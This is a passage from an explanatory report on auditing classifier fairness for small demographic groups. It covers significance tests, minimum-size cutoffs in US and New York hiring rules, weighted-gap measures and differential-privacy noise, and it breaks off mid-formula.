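The data needed to estimate the maximum subgroup discrepancy grows in proportion to the number of protected attributes, even though the number of subgroups grows exponentially, because every person in the data helps to estimate every subgroup's share. With 10,000 people, the inequality that gave the margins of error for selection rates shows that the measured population shares of 56 million subgroups are all within 0.033 of the true ones with 95 per cent probability.

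A margin of 0.033 is larger than a small group's entire share. If the employer selects 17 per cent of the four larger groups and nobody from the group of 200, that group makes up none of those selected and 2.4 per cent of those rejected. Its discrepancy is 0.024, which is within the margin even though the employer rejected everyone in the group.

### The smallest group that a test can show to be disadvantaged

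A significance test accounts for group size when checking whether chance could explain a gap. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with everyone outside it, using one of two tests.

1. The auditor counts the people selected and rejected, both inside and outside the group.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor divides the gap by its standard error and reports a violation if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.
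3. If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. It starts by treating every selection rate as equally plausible, updates this with the counts and draws many plausible pairs of rates for the group and the rest. The auditor reports a violation if the middle 95 per cent of the resulting gaps excludes zero.

Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues call the minimum size the resolution limit, and it depends on the classifier's overall rejection rate. If the classifier rejects half the population, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the test reports a disadvantage. If it rejects 90 per cent, even a group in which everyone is rejected must have at least 35 members. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the sizes below this limit a "no-power zone".

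The table applies the test to an employer that selects 17 per cent of everyone outside the group.

| Group size | Selected at the same rate as others | Most that can be selected for a significant disadvantage | Measured selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or fewer | 3 or fewer | no result is significant | – |
| 19 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 8 or 9 | 3 | 6% |
| 100 | 17 | 9 | 9% |
| 200 | 34 | 23 | 11.5% |
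| 600 | 102 | about 84 | 14% |

Selecting 26 people from the group of 200, as in the earlier example, fails the four-fifths rule, but the test finds no significant disadvantage. Selecting 84 people from a group of 600 passes the rule, with a ratio of 0.82, but the test finds a violation.

At low selection rates, favourable treatment of a group is much easier to detect than unfavourable treatment. If the population's selection rate is 17 per cent, a group of two people who are both selected is significantly favoured, but a group of 18 who are all rejected is not significantly disadvantaged.

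True positive rates are harder to test because they are calculated only from qualified people, so the samples are smaller. The employer's smallest group has 20 qualified members. If the true positive rate is 0.8 elsewhere, this group's disadvantage is statistically significant only when the classifier selects 12 or fewer of them. If the group's underlying rate is 0.6, the auditor has only a 58 per cent chance of detecting the gap of 20 percentage points. A non-significant result for a group this small is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

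Ferrara and colleagues compared their significance test with a fixed tolerance of 0.1 on the COMPAS and Adult data, using 20 random splits into training and test sets. For one small group in COMPAS, the fixed tolerance reported a violation in about half of the splits, depending on who was in the test set, while the significance test never did. For one large group in Adult, the gap was below 0.1 but statistically significant. They also plotted the size-weighted gap for every group and found that no single limit on it separated the significant violations from the rest.

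If a classifier treats 60 groups equally, about three will still appear to be treated unequally by chance. The Bonferroni correction makes such false alarms rare but raises the resolution limit. For the employer that selects 17 per cent, the smallest group in which a disadvantage can be detected grows from 19 members to 41 with 60 groups and to 61 with 2,592 groups.

The size-adaptive test protects small groups less than large ones, which some people reject on moral grounds. When groups are very small, its results also depend on the starting assumption about selection rates. Treating every rate as equally plausible has the same effect as adding one selected and one rejected person to the group, which matters a lot for a group of five and hardly at all for a group of 500.

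### Training that corrects only significant gaps

Noise also affects training, because many training methods penalize every measured gap, including gaps that chance produced in small groups. The classifier then loses accuracy by closing gaps that do not exist among future applicants. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this "fairness overfitting" and proposes a training method, SAFER, that mainly penalizes gaps too large to be due to chance.

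The paper measures unfairness by the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. Suppose two groups both have a measured gap of 0.12. If the larger group's interval runs from 0.03 to 0.21, its significant excess is 0.03. If the smaller group's interval runs from −0.05 to 0.29, its excess is zero. The paper averages the excess over all groups.

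The training algorithm can't optimize this average directly, because each person's decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the score threshold instead of changing gradually. SAFER therefore makes several substitutions.

- It replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth curve that rises steeply around the threshold. Using raw scores instead would be misleading, because two groups with average scores of 0.49 and 0.51 can have very different selection rates.
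- It penalizes a group's gap only to the extent that it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. This cutoff is called the gate. The algorithm treats the cutoff as fixed at each training step, since it could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the group's rate noisier.
- It works out the standard error from a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the data fit equal rates and unequal rates. The usual formula gives a standard error near zero when the classifier treats everyone in a tiny group alike, and would make that group's gap look overwhelming.
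- It adds a very small penalty with no gate, so that training does not stall when a gap is close to the cutoff.

If every gap is well below the cutoff, the gated penalty has almost no effect on the most accurate classifier. The paper proves this and calls it the safety property.

The experiments compared SAFER with other methods on five datasets, using true positive rates. The target for each method was the most accurate model whose average significant excess was at least 50 per cent below that of an unconstrained model. The table gives the log loss, which measures how far the scores are from the true labels, so lower is better. The middle column shows a method that penalizes every gap, and the last shows Agarwal and colleagues' game between a learner and an auditor.

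| Dataset | SAFER | Penalty on every gap | Learner–auditor game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 | none qualified |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 | none qualified |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 | none qualified |
| Taiwan credit | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.626 |
| US public health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

SAFER had the lowest loss on every dataset, but its lead over a penalty on every gap was small except on Adult, where training used only 4,522 people in 228 groups, with about five positive labels per group. On the German data, the difference was within the margin of error. The comparison with the game is less reliable because the two methods used different kinds of models.

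The gate's effect was clearest on the German data, where the training set had 500 people in 32 groups and almost no gap was significant. As the weight on fairness rose, SAFER's log loss stayed near 0.53, while the version without a gate reached 0.69, the same loss as a model that gives everyone a score of 0.5. The ungated penalty had made the scores nearly useless in order to reduce gaps that may have been noise.

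The experiments measure every method by the significant excess, which SAFER was designed to reduce. Closing a real but non-significant gap in a small group would not improve a method's result. The paper acknowledges that such a gap can go uncorrected because SAFER applies no pressure to reduce it. An employer that uses SAFER and then audits with a significance test could miss the same gap in both training and the audit.

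### How many attributes a model can use

Medical models often use personal details, such as sex or HIV status, that patients provide on the understanding that everyone who does so will get a better prediction. To check this, the auditor tests whether a personalized model, which uses these details, is more accurate in every group than a generic model, which doesn't. This differs from checking for equality between groups.

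Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a model performs for each group. *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction* (Paes, Long and colleagues, 2022) compares models with and without personalization on the Adult data, using eight groups formed by sex, race and immigration status. On held-out data, personalization reduced the overall error rate from 19.5 to 19.3 per cent, but raised it from 21.6 to 24.4 per cent among the 667 non-white men recorded as residents.

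Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and halves their average size. Paes and colleagues proved that with 19 such attributes, no test could reliably verify a benefit to every group, even with data on all 8 billion people in the world.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened this bound and extended it to groups of unequal size. If K equal groups have m members each, and the auditor wants to distinguish a gain in accuracy of at least ε in every group from no gain in at least one, every test has a worst-case error probability of at least

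½ × (1 − √((1 + ε²)^m − 1) / (2√K)).

The table applies this to 8 billion people and a gain of one percentage point.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People per group | Lowest possible error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 122,070 | 0.06 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 61,035 | 0.49 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 30,518 | 0.50 |

For a gain of this size, the tighter bound therefore rules out verification already at 17 attributes, rather than at 19. The change between 16 and 17 is abrupt because m is an exponent in the formula, so halving the groups has a large effect.

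Ordinary datasets reach the limit much sooner. With 100 people and one attribute, the error probability is above 40 per cent. With five attributes, reducing the error probability to 5 per cent takes at least 46,500 people in each of the 32 groups, or about 1.5 million in total. If the auditor only needs to verify a gain of five percentage points, 1,900 people per group could be enough.

Cornelis and colleagues also examined hospital records of 13,337 critical care patients, divided into four groups by age and race. They predicted whether a patient would stay longer than three days and looked for a gain of at least 0.2 percentage points. Personalization appeared to raise accuracy by 0.6 points for white patients over 45 and to lower it by 2.2 points for non-white patients aged 18 to 45. But the bound on the error probability was above 40 per cent, so the data were insufficient for a reliable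 test.

When the models instead predicted the length of stay in days, which carries more information about each patient than a yes-or-no answer, the bound for prediction accuracy fell below 5 per cent. The personalized model appeared to help all four groups, and the test supported a gain for each.

These limits apply to auditors who assume nothing about how the groups are related. An auditor who assumes, for example, that the effect of age is the same for every race can pool data across groups and verify a benefit with far fewer people. The result then depends on that assumption, and the small groups have too little data to test it.

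## Minimum group sizes and who they leave out

When a group is too small for a test to show that a classifier disadvantages it, auditors and regulators often relax the fairness requirement for that group. They have four common ways of doing so:

- set a minimum share of the data or of the workforce and skip every group below it;
- merge small groups into a category such as "Other";
- drop the members of small groups from the data;
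- multiply each group's gap by its share of the data, so that gaps in small groups count for little.

All four make the results less noisy, but they also allow a classifier to treat some people badly without failing the check.

### Weighting gaps by group size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proposed the weighting as part of a remedy for classifiers that look fair for each attribute separately but treat combined groups very differently. Their remedy is to check a whole family of groups, such as every combination of attributes. Many of these groups are tiny, so the check allows larger gaps in smaller groups. For selection rates, it requires every group in the family to satisfy

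group's share × |group's selection rate − overall selection rate| ≤ tolerance.

Multiplying the left side by the number of applicants gives the number of extra selections a disadvantaged group would need to reach the overall rate. With 10,000 applicants, a tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 100 selections in any group, whatever its size.

When a fairness check multiplies the gap between two rates by the group's share of the data, a group with a share below 1 per cent always passes at a tolerance of 0.01, because two rates can't differ by more than 1. Himmelreich and colleagues make this point about accuracy. A classifier could be wrong about every member of such a group and right about everyone else and still pass the check.

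For selection rates, a wider range of groups is unprotected, because a group's rate can fall below the overall rate by at most the overall rate itself. The next table shows the results if the employer excludes one group and treats the other four as before. In the third column, the employer selects nobody from the group. In the last column, it rejects all of the group's qualified members, and the table uses the matching measure for true positive rates, whose weight is the share of all applicants who are both in the group and qualified.

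| Size of the excluded group | Share | Weighted gap in selection rates | Weighted gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 60% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 1,200 | 12% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 600 | 6% | 0.0096 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.003 | 0.002 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, the employer could reject everyone in the group of 600 or everyone in the group of 200 and still pass. It could also reject every qualified person in any one of the three smallest groups.

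Kearns and his co-authors protect only groups that a reasonably simple rule can define. They do not try to protect every possible subset, because the people a classifier misclassifies are themselves a subset. Limiting the groups this way also lets an auditor generalize from a large enough dataset to the population.

### Why auditing many groups is hard

An auditor can calculate a rate for each of five groups, but dozens of attributes produce too many combinations to list, so the auditor has to search for the worst-treated group. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem.

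The connection comes from the weighting. A group's share multiplied by its gap equals

P(member and selected) − P(member) × P(selected),

which is the covariance between belonging to the group and being selected. A group with a large weighted gap is therefore a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance. Finding such a rule in a family, without assuming that any rule in it fits perfectly, is called weak agnostic learning. Learning theorists have shown that this is computationally hard in the worst case, even for families as simple as combinations of attribute values ("women over 60 with a disability"). No fast algorithm can therefore be sure of finding every violation, however much data the auditor has.

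Auditing can still work in practice, because standard learning methods, such as logistic regression, often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case, and any method that learns well on a particular dataset can also audit on it. An auditor who finds a badly treated group this way can confirm it by calculating one rate, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Kearns and his co-authors build this search into training. In the learner–auditor game of Agarwal and colleagues, the auditor keeps multipliers for each group, which is impractical with millions of groups. Here the auditor instead runs a learning method in each round to find the worst-treated group. One version provably finishes in a reasonable number of rounds if the learning method always succeeds. A simpler version, in which each side responds to the other's average past behaviour, runs faster but is only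 guaranteed to converge eventually. On a dataset about US communities and crime, the simpler version roughly equalized false positive rates, weighted by group size, across all groups that a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes can define, and the classifiers remained usefully accurate.

### The 2 per cent provision in US federal guidelines

The US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, also set a minimum group size. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice jointly brought the guidelines into effect with *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978). Under *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (EEOC, 2016), employers should check at least once a year for adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate, on each group that makes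 up at least 2 per cent of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. Employers with 100 or fewer workers may keep simpler records, which need to cover race and national origin only for groups that make up more than 2 per cent of the local labour force.

In a companion section, the EEOC (2024) lists the groups as the two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories: Black, American Indian, Asian (including Pacific Islander), Hispanic, and non-Hispanic white people. The guidelines explicitly exclude age and disability, so they give employers no minimum size for age bins.

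Whether the guidelines still matter is in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch, concluded on 9 June 2026 that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. But Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims.

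The EEOC plans to rescind its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December 2026, so the 2 per cent provision is probably still formally in force. The Labor Department's copy, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in place in June.

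### The 2 per cent rule in New York City

New York City regulates software that scores or classifies job candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers may not use such a tool without a bias audit and notices to candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). *Local Law 144 of 2021* takes the audit's categories from the EEO-1 report, a federal form on which employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity.

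The Rules of the City of New York's *Bias Audit* requires the auditor of a tool that selects candidates to calculate each category's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any category. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the audit data. The published summary must then give the reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lists this exclusion among the changes made after public comments.

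The rule took effect on 6 May 2023. It was still in the city's published code in November 2025 and appears to be in force in December 2026. The city's law refers to the federal EEO-1 report, which the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish. If that happens, the law will refer to a form that employers no longer file, although the examples in the city's rules name every category.

The employer's smallest group, with 200 of 10,000 applicants, sits exactly on the 2 per cent line, where small differences in wording matter.

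| Rule | What the share is measured against | Wording of the cut | Result for a group at exactly 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal guidelines, main rule | Local labour force or relevant workforce | "At least" 2 per cent | The employer checks it every year |
| Federal guidelines, 100 or fewer workers | Local labour force | "More than" 2 per cent | The employer needs no records for it |
| New York City | Audit data | May leave out "less than" 2 per cent | The auditor must report its impact ratio |

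In New York, one more application from any other group would reduce the small group's share to 200 of 10,001 applicants, or 1.9998 per cent, and the auditor could then leave out its ratio. Under the federal guidelines, the number of applicants doesn't matter, so the employer would still have to check the group if it made up 5 per cent of the local labour force and 2 per cent of applicants.

Combining attributes puts more people in groups below the 2 per cent cutoff. If half of the 200 are women, those women make up 1 per cent of the data, and the auditor can leave their ratio out of the combined table. At most 50 separate groups can each hold 2 per cent of a dataset, so if there were 60 equally large groups, all of them would fall below the cutoff.

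### What a cut by share gets wrong

A group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether an auditor can measure its selection rate reliably, because reliability depends on the number of people in the group. The examples in the New York rules show that a percentage can mislead in either direction.

In the main example, the combined table covers 2,571 applicants in 14 categories, only one of which has an impact ratio below 0.8. That category consists of 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.789. Because they make up 0.7 per cent of the data, the auditor may drop their ratio, which would leave none below 0.8. But their ratio is mostly noise, since selecting one more of these women would have raised it to 0.90.

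The second example has only 168 applicants. Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and women are separate categories, each with four people, or 2.4 per cent of the total. The auditor therefore has to report their ratios, even though one decision changes a four-person group's selection rate by 25 percentage points. In an audit of a million applicants, a group of 19,900 would fall below the threshold, but a selection rate of about 17 per cent measured on that many people is accurate to within about half a point.

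### Merging and dropping

Merging a small group into a larger category gives a reliable rate, but that rate describes the whole category. The federal guidelines count Pacific Islanders as Asian, while New York lists them separately. In the city's main example, the tool selected 302 of 616 Asian applicants and 52 of 119 Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, which gives impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.85. Under the federal categories, the two groups have a combined ratio of 0.93. The Pacific Islanders' lower rate barely affects the result because Asian applicants outnumber them five to one.

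Merging small groups into one category can hide the complete exclusion of one of them. Suppose the employer's smallest group is an "Other" category made up of 30 people from one minority and 170 from several others. If the employer selects none of the 30 and 29 of the 170, the category's selection rate is 14.5 per cent. The rate in the larger groups is 17 per cent, so the ratio is 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule.

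Dropping people removes even this diluted protection. The New York example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown, and ten of the 14 combined categories are smaller than that. The audit must publish the number left out, so readers can at least see how many people it missed. But no ratio in the audit would show whether a tool treated people who decline to give their race worse than others.

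### Three tests for a fairness measure

Himmelreich and his co-authors propose three tests that any measure for small groups should pass, and they apply them to several published measures, including the weighted gap. The same reasoning extends to the other devices.

**Minimal justice** means that the standard must not be lower for some groups, particularly those with a history of discrimination. It requires only that disadvantaged groups get no less weight than others. The weighted gap fails this requirement because a group that is ten times smaller may have a gap ten times larger. Minimum shares and dropping small groups fail more abruptly, because no standard applies to groups below the cutoff. Merging groups fails because the standard applies to the merged category's average, which can be fair while one group in it does badly. These failures are serious if small groups in the data are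 often disadvantaged. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that disadvantaged groups tend to be under-represented in data, so a group that looks small there may be large in the population.

**Consistent conceptualization** means that a measure must apply one idea of fairness throughout. Most measures aim at equality, and a measure that requires equality but exempts some people is inconsistent. Himmelreich and colleagues make this objection to a measure by Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau, which limits the expected share of people who face more than a set amount of discrimination. If that limit were 3 per cent, the employer could exclude the whole group of 200. Minimum shares and dropping face the same objection. Merging makes the comparison depend on headcount, so a Pacific Islander might be compared as a Pacific Islander in one audit and as an Asian applicant in another. The weighted gap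 is easier to defend on this test because it consistently limits how many decisions in any group depart from the overall rate. That aim is coherent, but it is different from equality between groups.

**Incentive compatibility** means that a measure must not reward anyone for collecting less data or for making predictions they know to be wrong. Demographic parity can reward knowingly wrong predictions when base rates differ, because it then rules out perfect classifiers. The weighted gap can reward collecting less data. Suppose a classifier is accurate for 85 per cent of people overall but for only 15 per cent of a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the employer collects more data on the minority until it makes up 20 per cent, with the same accuracies, the weighted gap rises to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. (The paper gives 0.014, which is too low.)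 A classifier that passed at any tolerance between 0.007 and 0.14 would now fail, although it treats nobody differently.

In reality, overall accuracy would fall as the badly served group grew. If accuracy for everyone else stayed the same, overall accuracy would drop from 85 to about 72 per cent, and the weighted gap would be 0.11. At a tolerance of 0.05, collecting more data would still move the employer from passing to failing.

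Himmelreich and colleagues also tested this on benchmark datasets, using groups that made up at most 10 per cent of the people. They trained models on larger and larger samples of one small group while keeping everyone else in the data. The weighted gap rose for every small group in census and bank data. In a medical survey and data on Titanic passengers, it rose for nearly all of them, at least at first. When they enlarged the whole dataset instead, the weighted gap stayed level or tended to fall. The perverse incentive therefore applies to collecting more data on a small group specifically, which is what such a group needs most.

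New York's cutoff creates a similar incentive, because an employer with 199 applicants from a group among 10,000 doesn't have to report the group's ratio, but would with two more applicants from the group. Merging also creates this incentive if collecting more data would move a group out of "Other" and reveal its gap. The federal guidelines do better, because an employer can't shrink a group's share of the local labour force by collecting fewer records. They also let agencies infer adverse impact when an employer has failed to keep the required data and employs fewer people from a group than the group's share of the labour market would suggest. An auditor could fix the weighted gap similarly, by taking each group's share from a census instead of the dataset.

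### Fair until shown unfair, or the reverse

Himmelreich et al. suggest replacing equality with a minimum, so that a classifier is fair if it performs at or above some level c for every group. The auditor then has to decide which side bears the burden of proof.

The "optimist" presumes that the classifier is fair and rejects this only if the data show that some group is below c. The "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show that every group is above c. For a rate m measured on n people, the optimist compares c with the upper end of a range and the pessimist with the lower end:

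m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

Suppose the employer must select at least 70 per cent of the qualified people in every group, so c = 0.7. The next table applies both approaches to the 20 qualified people in the smallest group.

| Qualified people selected, out of 20 | Upper end | Lower end | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 | unfair | unfair |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.37 | fair | unfair |
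| 16 | 0.95 | 0.65 | fair | unfair |
| 17 | 0.98 | 0.72 | fair | fair |

For any result from 11 to 16, the verdict depends only on who bears the burden of proof. Both approaches make frequent mistakes with so few people. The optimist has a 41 per cent chance of accepting a classifier whose true rate in this group is only 0.5, and the pessimist has a 59 per cent chance of rejecting one whose true rate is 0.8, well above the minimum.

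If the measured rate is 0.8 in all five groups, the pessimist would reject the classifier only because of the smallest group, where the rate was measured on just 20 qualified people. The classifier would pass if the same rate were measured on 44. The pessimist's approach therefore gives the employer a reason to find 24 more qualified people from that group, while under the optimist's approach the employer risks failing if it collects more data.

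Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's approach can reward ignorance in this way. It mostly did not in their experiments on 18 datasets, because models improved as they received more data on the critical group, and the upper end of the range tended to rise. However, they measured accuracy on all of a group's members, including people in the training data, which weakens this evidence.

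Both approaches pass the test of minimal justice, because c is the same for every group and only the number of people in a group matters, not its share. Both also treat fairness as everyone getting enough, so they ignore inequality above the minimum. A classifier that selected 99 per cent of qualified people in four groups and 75 per cent in the fifth could pass, given enough data.

The formula can mislead for very small groups. If a group has only one qualified person and the classifier selects them, the range shrinks to a single point at 1, and even a cautious reading based on the low end of the range accepts the classifier as perfect for that group. An exact calculation avoids this, and would require 18 of the 20 qualified people to be selected instead of 17.

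The right burden depends on the stakes. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the pessimist's approach fits uses with greater ethical risks. But if it were applied to every small group, it would reject almost any classifier. An employer with 60 groups, most with a handful of qualified members, could never show that its classifier was fair, however good it was.

### The defence of cut-offs

Defenders of a minimum size argue that a standard offers no protection if nobody can test whether it is met. Under the size-adaptive test of Ferrara and colleagues, even rejecting everyone in a group of 18 is not significant evidence of disadvantage when the selection rate elsewhere is 17 per cent. Publishing a ratio for such a small group can present noise as a result and mislead in both directions. Readers may treat 0.789 for 17 women as a finding, and an employer can raise it to 0.90 by selecting one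 more of them, without improving the tool.

This is a good argument against drawing conclusions from tiny groups, but it does not justify the cuts in use. For an employer that selects 17 per cent of applicants, the test can detect total exclusion in a group of 19. New York's cut in a pool of 10,000 is 200, about ten times as large. Suppose the employer rejects all 199 applicants from a group just below that cut. If they had the same chance of selection as everyone else, the probability of this would be 0.83¹⁹⁹, less than one in a quadrillion. New York still requires the auditor to publish the group's count and selection rate, so a careful reader could notice the rejections, but the audit can omit the ratio that would draw attention to them. A cut based on the number of people needed to detect a serious gap would fit the argument better than one based on share of the pool.

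A group that is too small to test on one year's data may be large enough when several years are combined. Under the federal guidelines, employers should keep collecting data when there have been too few selections to judge, and may use evidence from a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. If an employer selects 26 of the 200 applicants in its smallest group and 17 per cent of other applicants, the gap is not statistically significant. If it selects 52 of 400 over two years and the rate for other applicants stays at 17 per cent, the gap is significant. Pooling works only if the employer uses the same tool in the same way throughout, which is less likely when vendors update their models every few months.

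A standard can protect people even when outsiders can't test whether it is met. An employer can still follow it, for example by applying the same score threshold to a group of 18 as to everyone else, or by reviewing each rejection in that group by hand. Explicitly exempting small groups removes the reason to do so. Without an exemption, an auditor can report "not enough data to judge" for such a group, without accusing the employer or certifying the classifier as fair.

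## What privacy costs when a group is small

Publishing a small group's audit results can expose the people in the group. If an audit shows that an employer selected none of the 18 applicants from one minority, anyone who knows that a neighbour from that minority applied also knows that the neighbour was rejected. Larger groups face the same problem when an employer publishes figures repeatedly. If the number selected rises from 23 to 24 after one more person applies, the employer must have selected that person.

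Training a fair classifier raises similar difficulties because it requires data on who belongs to which group. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues note in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019) that US law prevents lenders from using race in credit scoring models, and that EU rules restrict even the collection of racial data. Other researchers had proposed encrypted computation, in which a company that holds applicants' records and a regulator that holds their races train a classifier together without showing each other the data. Jagielski and co-authors object that the finished classifier can reveal the data. For example, a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, stores some of its training records, so one trained with race as a feature reveals the race of everyone whose record it stores.

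### Differential privacy and Laplace noise

Differential privacy limits what a result can reveal about any one person. An algorithm M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely, and at ε = 1 the limit is 2.7 times. A common relaxation adds a tiny number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality, which allows rare exceptions to the limit.

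The guarantee does not stop anyone from learning general patterns. If postcode predicts race, a private algorithm can reveal that pattern, and a company can use it to guess a customer's race. The guess would be about as good if the customer had never supplied their data.

The simplest way to publish a count privately is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. Its density at x is e^(−|x|/b)/(2b), where b is the scale, and its standard deviation is √2 × b. When one person joins or leaves the data, a count changes by at most 1. Shifting the distribution by 1 changes its density by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so a scale of 1/ε is enough for ε-differential privacy.

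This noise is equally large for a count of 20 and a count of 20,000. A rate is a count divided by the size of the group, so if that size is public, the noise on the rate has a standard deviation of

√2/(ε × n_a).

Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the group's size. The table compares the two for the employer's five groups at a true positive rate of 0.8.

| Qualified people in the group | Sampling error of the true positive rate | Privacy noise, ε = 1 | Privacy noise, ε = 0.1 |
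|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.071 |
| 120 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.118 |
| 60 | 0.052 | 0.024 | 0.236 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.707 |

Sampling error and privacy noise are equal when a group has 2/(ε² × r(1 − r)) qualified people, where r is the true rate. For a rate of 0.8, this is about 13 people at ε = 1 and 1,250 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, sampling error is therefore larger than privacy noise in all five groups, although privacy noise still raises the smallest group's total error from 0.089 to 0.114. At ε = 0.1, privacy noise is larger in every group, and the smallest group's published rate is useless.

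Privacy noise also affects demographic parity less than equalized odds. The smallest group's selection rate uses all 200 members, so that noise is 0.007 at ε = 1, well below the sampling error of 0.027.

Doubling the number of qualified people in a group halves the Laplace noise added for privacy but cuts sampling error by only 29 per cent. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) understates the difference in noise between a group of 10,000 people and a group of 100, giving the smaller group 10 times as much. The ratio for Laplace noise is 100, as a later formula in the paper implies, and 10 is the ratio for sampling error.

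### Which change the guarantee covers

These figures are for a guarantee that covers one person joining or leaving the data. Jagielski and colleagues protect only group membership, so their guarantee covers a change in one person's group while that person's features and true label stay the same. Such a change lowers one group's count by 1 and raises another's by 1, so the noise needs a scale of 2/ε, twice as large as before.

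Group sizes are no longer public either, because they depend on everyone's group membership. Suppose the classifier selects 16 of the 20 qualified people in the smallest group and rejects four. At ε = 1, the employer must add noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 people to each count. This noise causes an error of about 0.12 in the true positive rate, which is more than the sampling error.

The number of groups doesn't affect the noise as long as the groups don't overlap. Each person then belongs to only one group, so adding a person changes one count whether there are two groups or 60. The employer can therefore use the full ε for every group, a rule known as parallel composition.

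Overlapping groups divide the privacy budget, the total ε the employer allows. The employer's two sexes, six races and five age bins define 125 overlapping groups, and each person belongs to seven of them (their sex, their race, their age bin, three pairs and the full combination). Publishing all 125 counts within a total of ε requires adding noise of scale 7/ε to each. With twelve attributes, each person would belong to 4,095 groups.

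The employer can often reduce this noise by publishing only the 60 full combinations, each with noise of scale 1/ε, and adding them up. Adding published counts doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because any calculation on a private result stays private if it doesn't use the data again. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise on a count at ε = 1.

| Group | Noise on each of the 125 counts | Noise on the 60 combinations, then added up |
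|---|---|---|
| Women of one race in one age bin | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Women in one age bin | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| All women | 9.9 | 7.7 |

The privacy guarantee also weakens each time the same people's data is reused. Twelve monthly audits of the same workforce at ε = 0.1 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 1.2. For algorithms that use the data many times, allowing a small δ gives a tighter bound, which grows with the square root of the number of uses. For 10,000 uses at ε = 0.001, simple addition gives a total of 10, while the tighter bound is about 0.96 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

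### Adding noise to group adjustments

Jagielski and colleagues made private versions of two methods for equalized odds. The simpler one adapts the approach of Hardt and colleagues, who adjust a finished classifier separately for each group.

1. The employer trains a classifier on features and true labels, without group membership.
2. For each group, it counts how many qualified and unqualified people the classifier selects and rejects. This gives four counts per group.
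3. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every count.
4. It uses the noisy counts to find the most accurate adjustment that satisfies equalized odds, with a slightly loosened tolerance to allow for the noise. The adjustment is a set of probabilities, such as "select 90 per cent of the people in this group whom the classifier would select".

Only step 2 uses group membership, and step 3 protects it. Let n_min be the number of people in the smallest cell. With probability at least 1 − β, the cost of privacy is at most

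extra error = 24K × ln(4K/β)/(n × ε)

extra gap = 8 × ln(4K/β)/(n_min × ε − 4 × ln(4K/β)).

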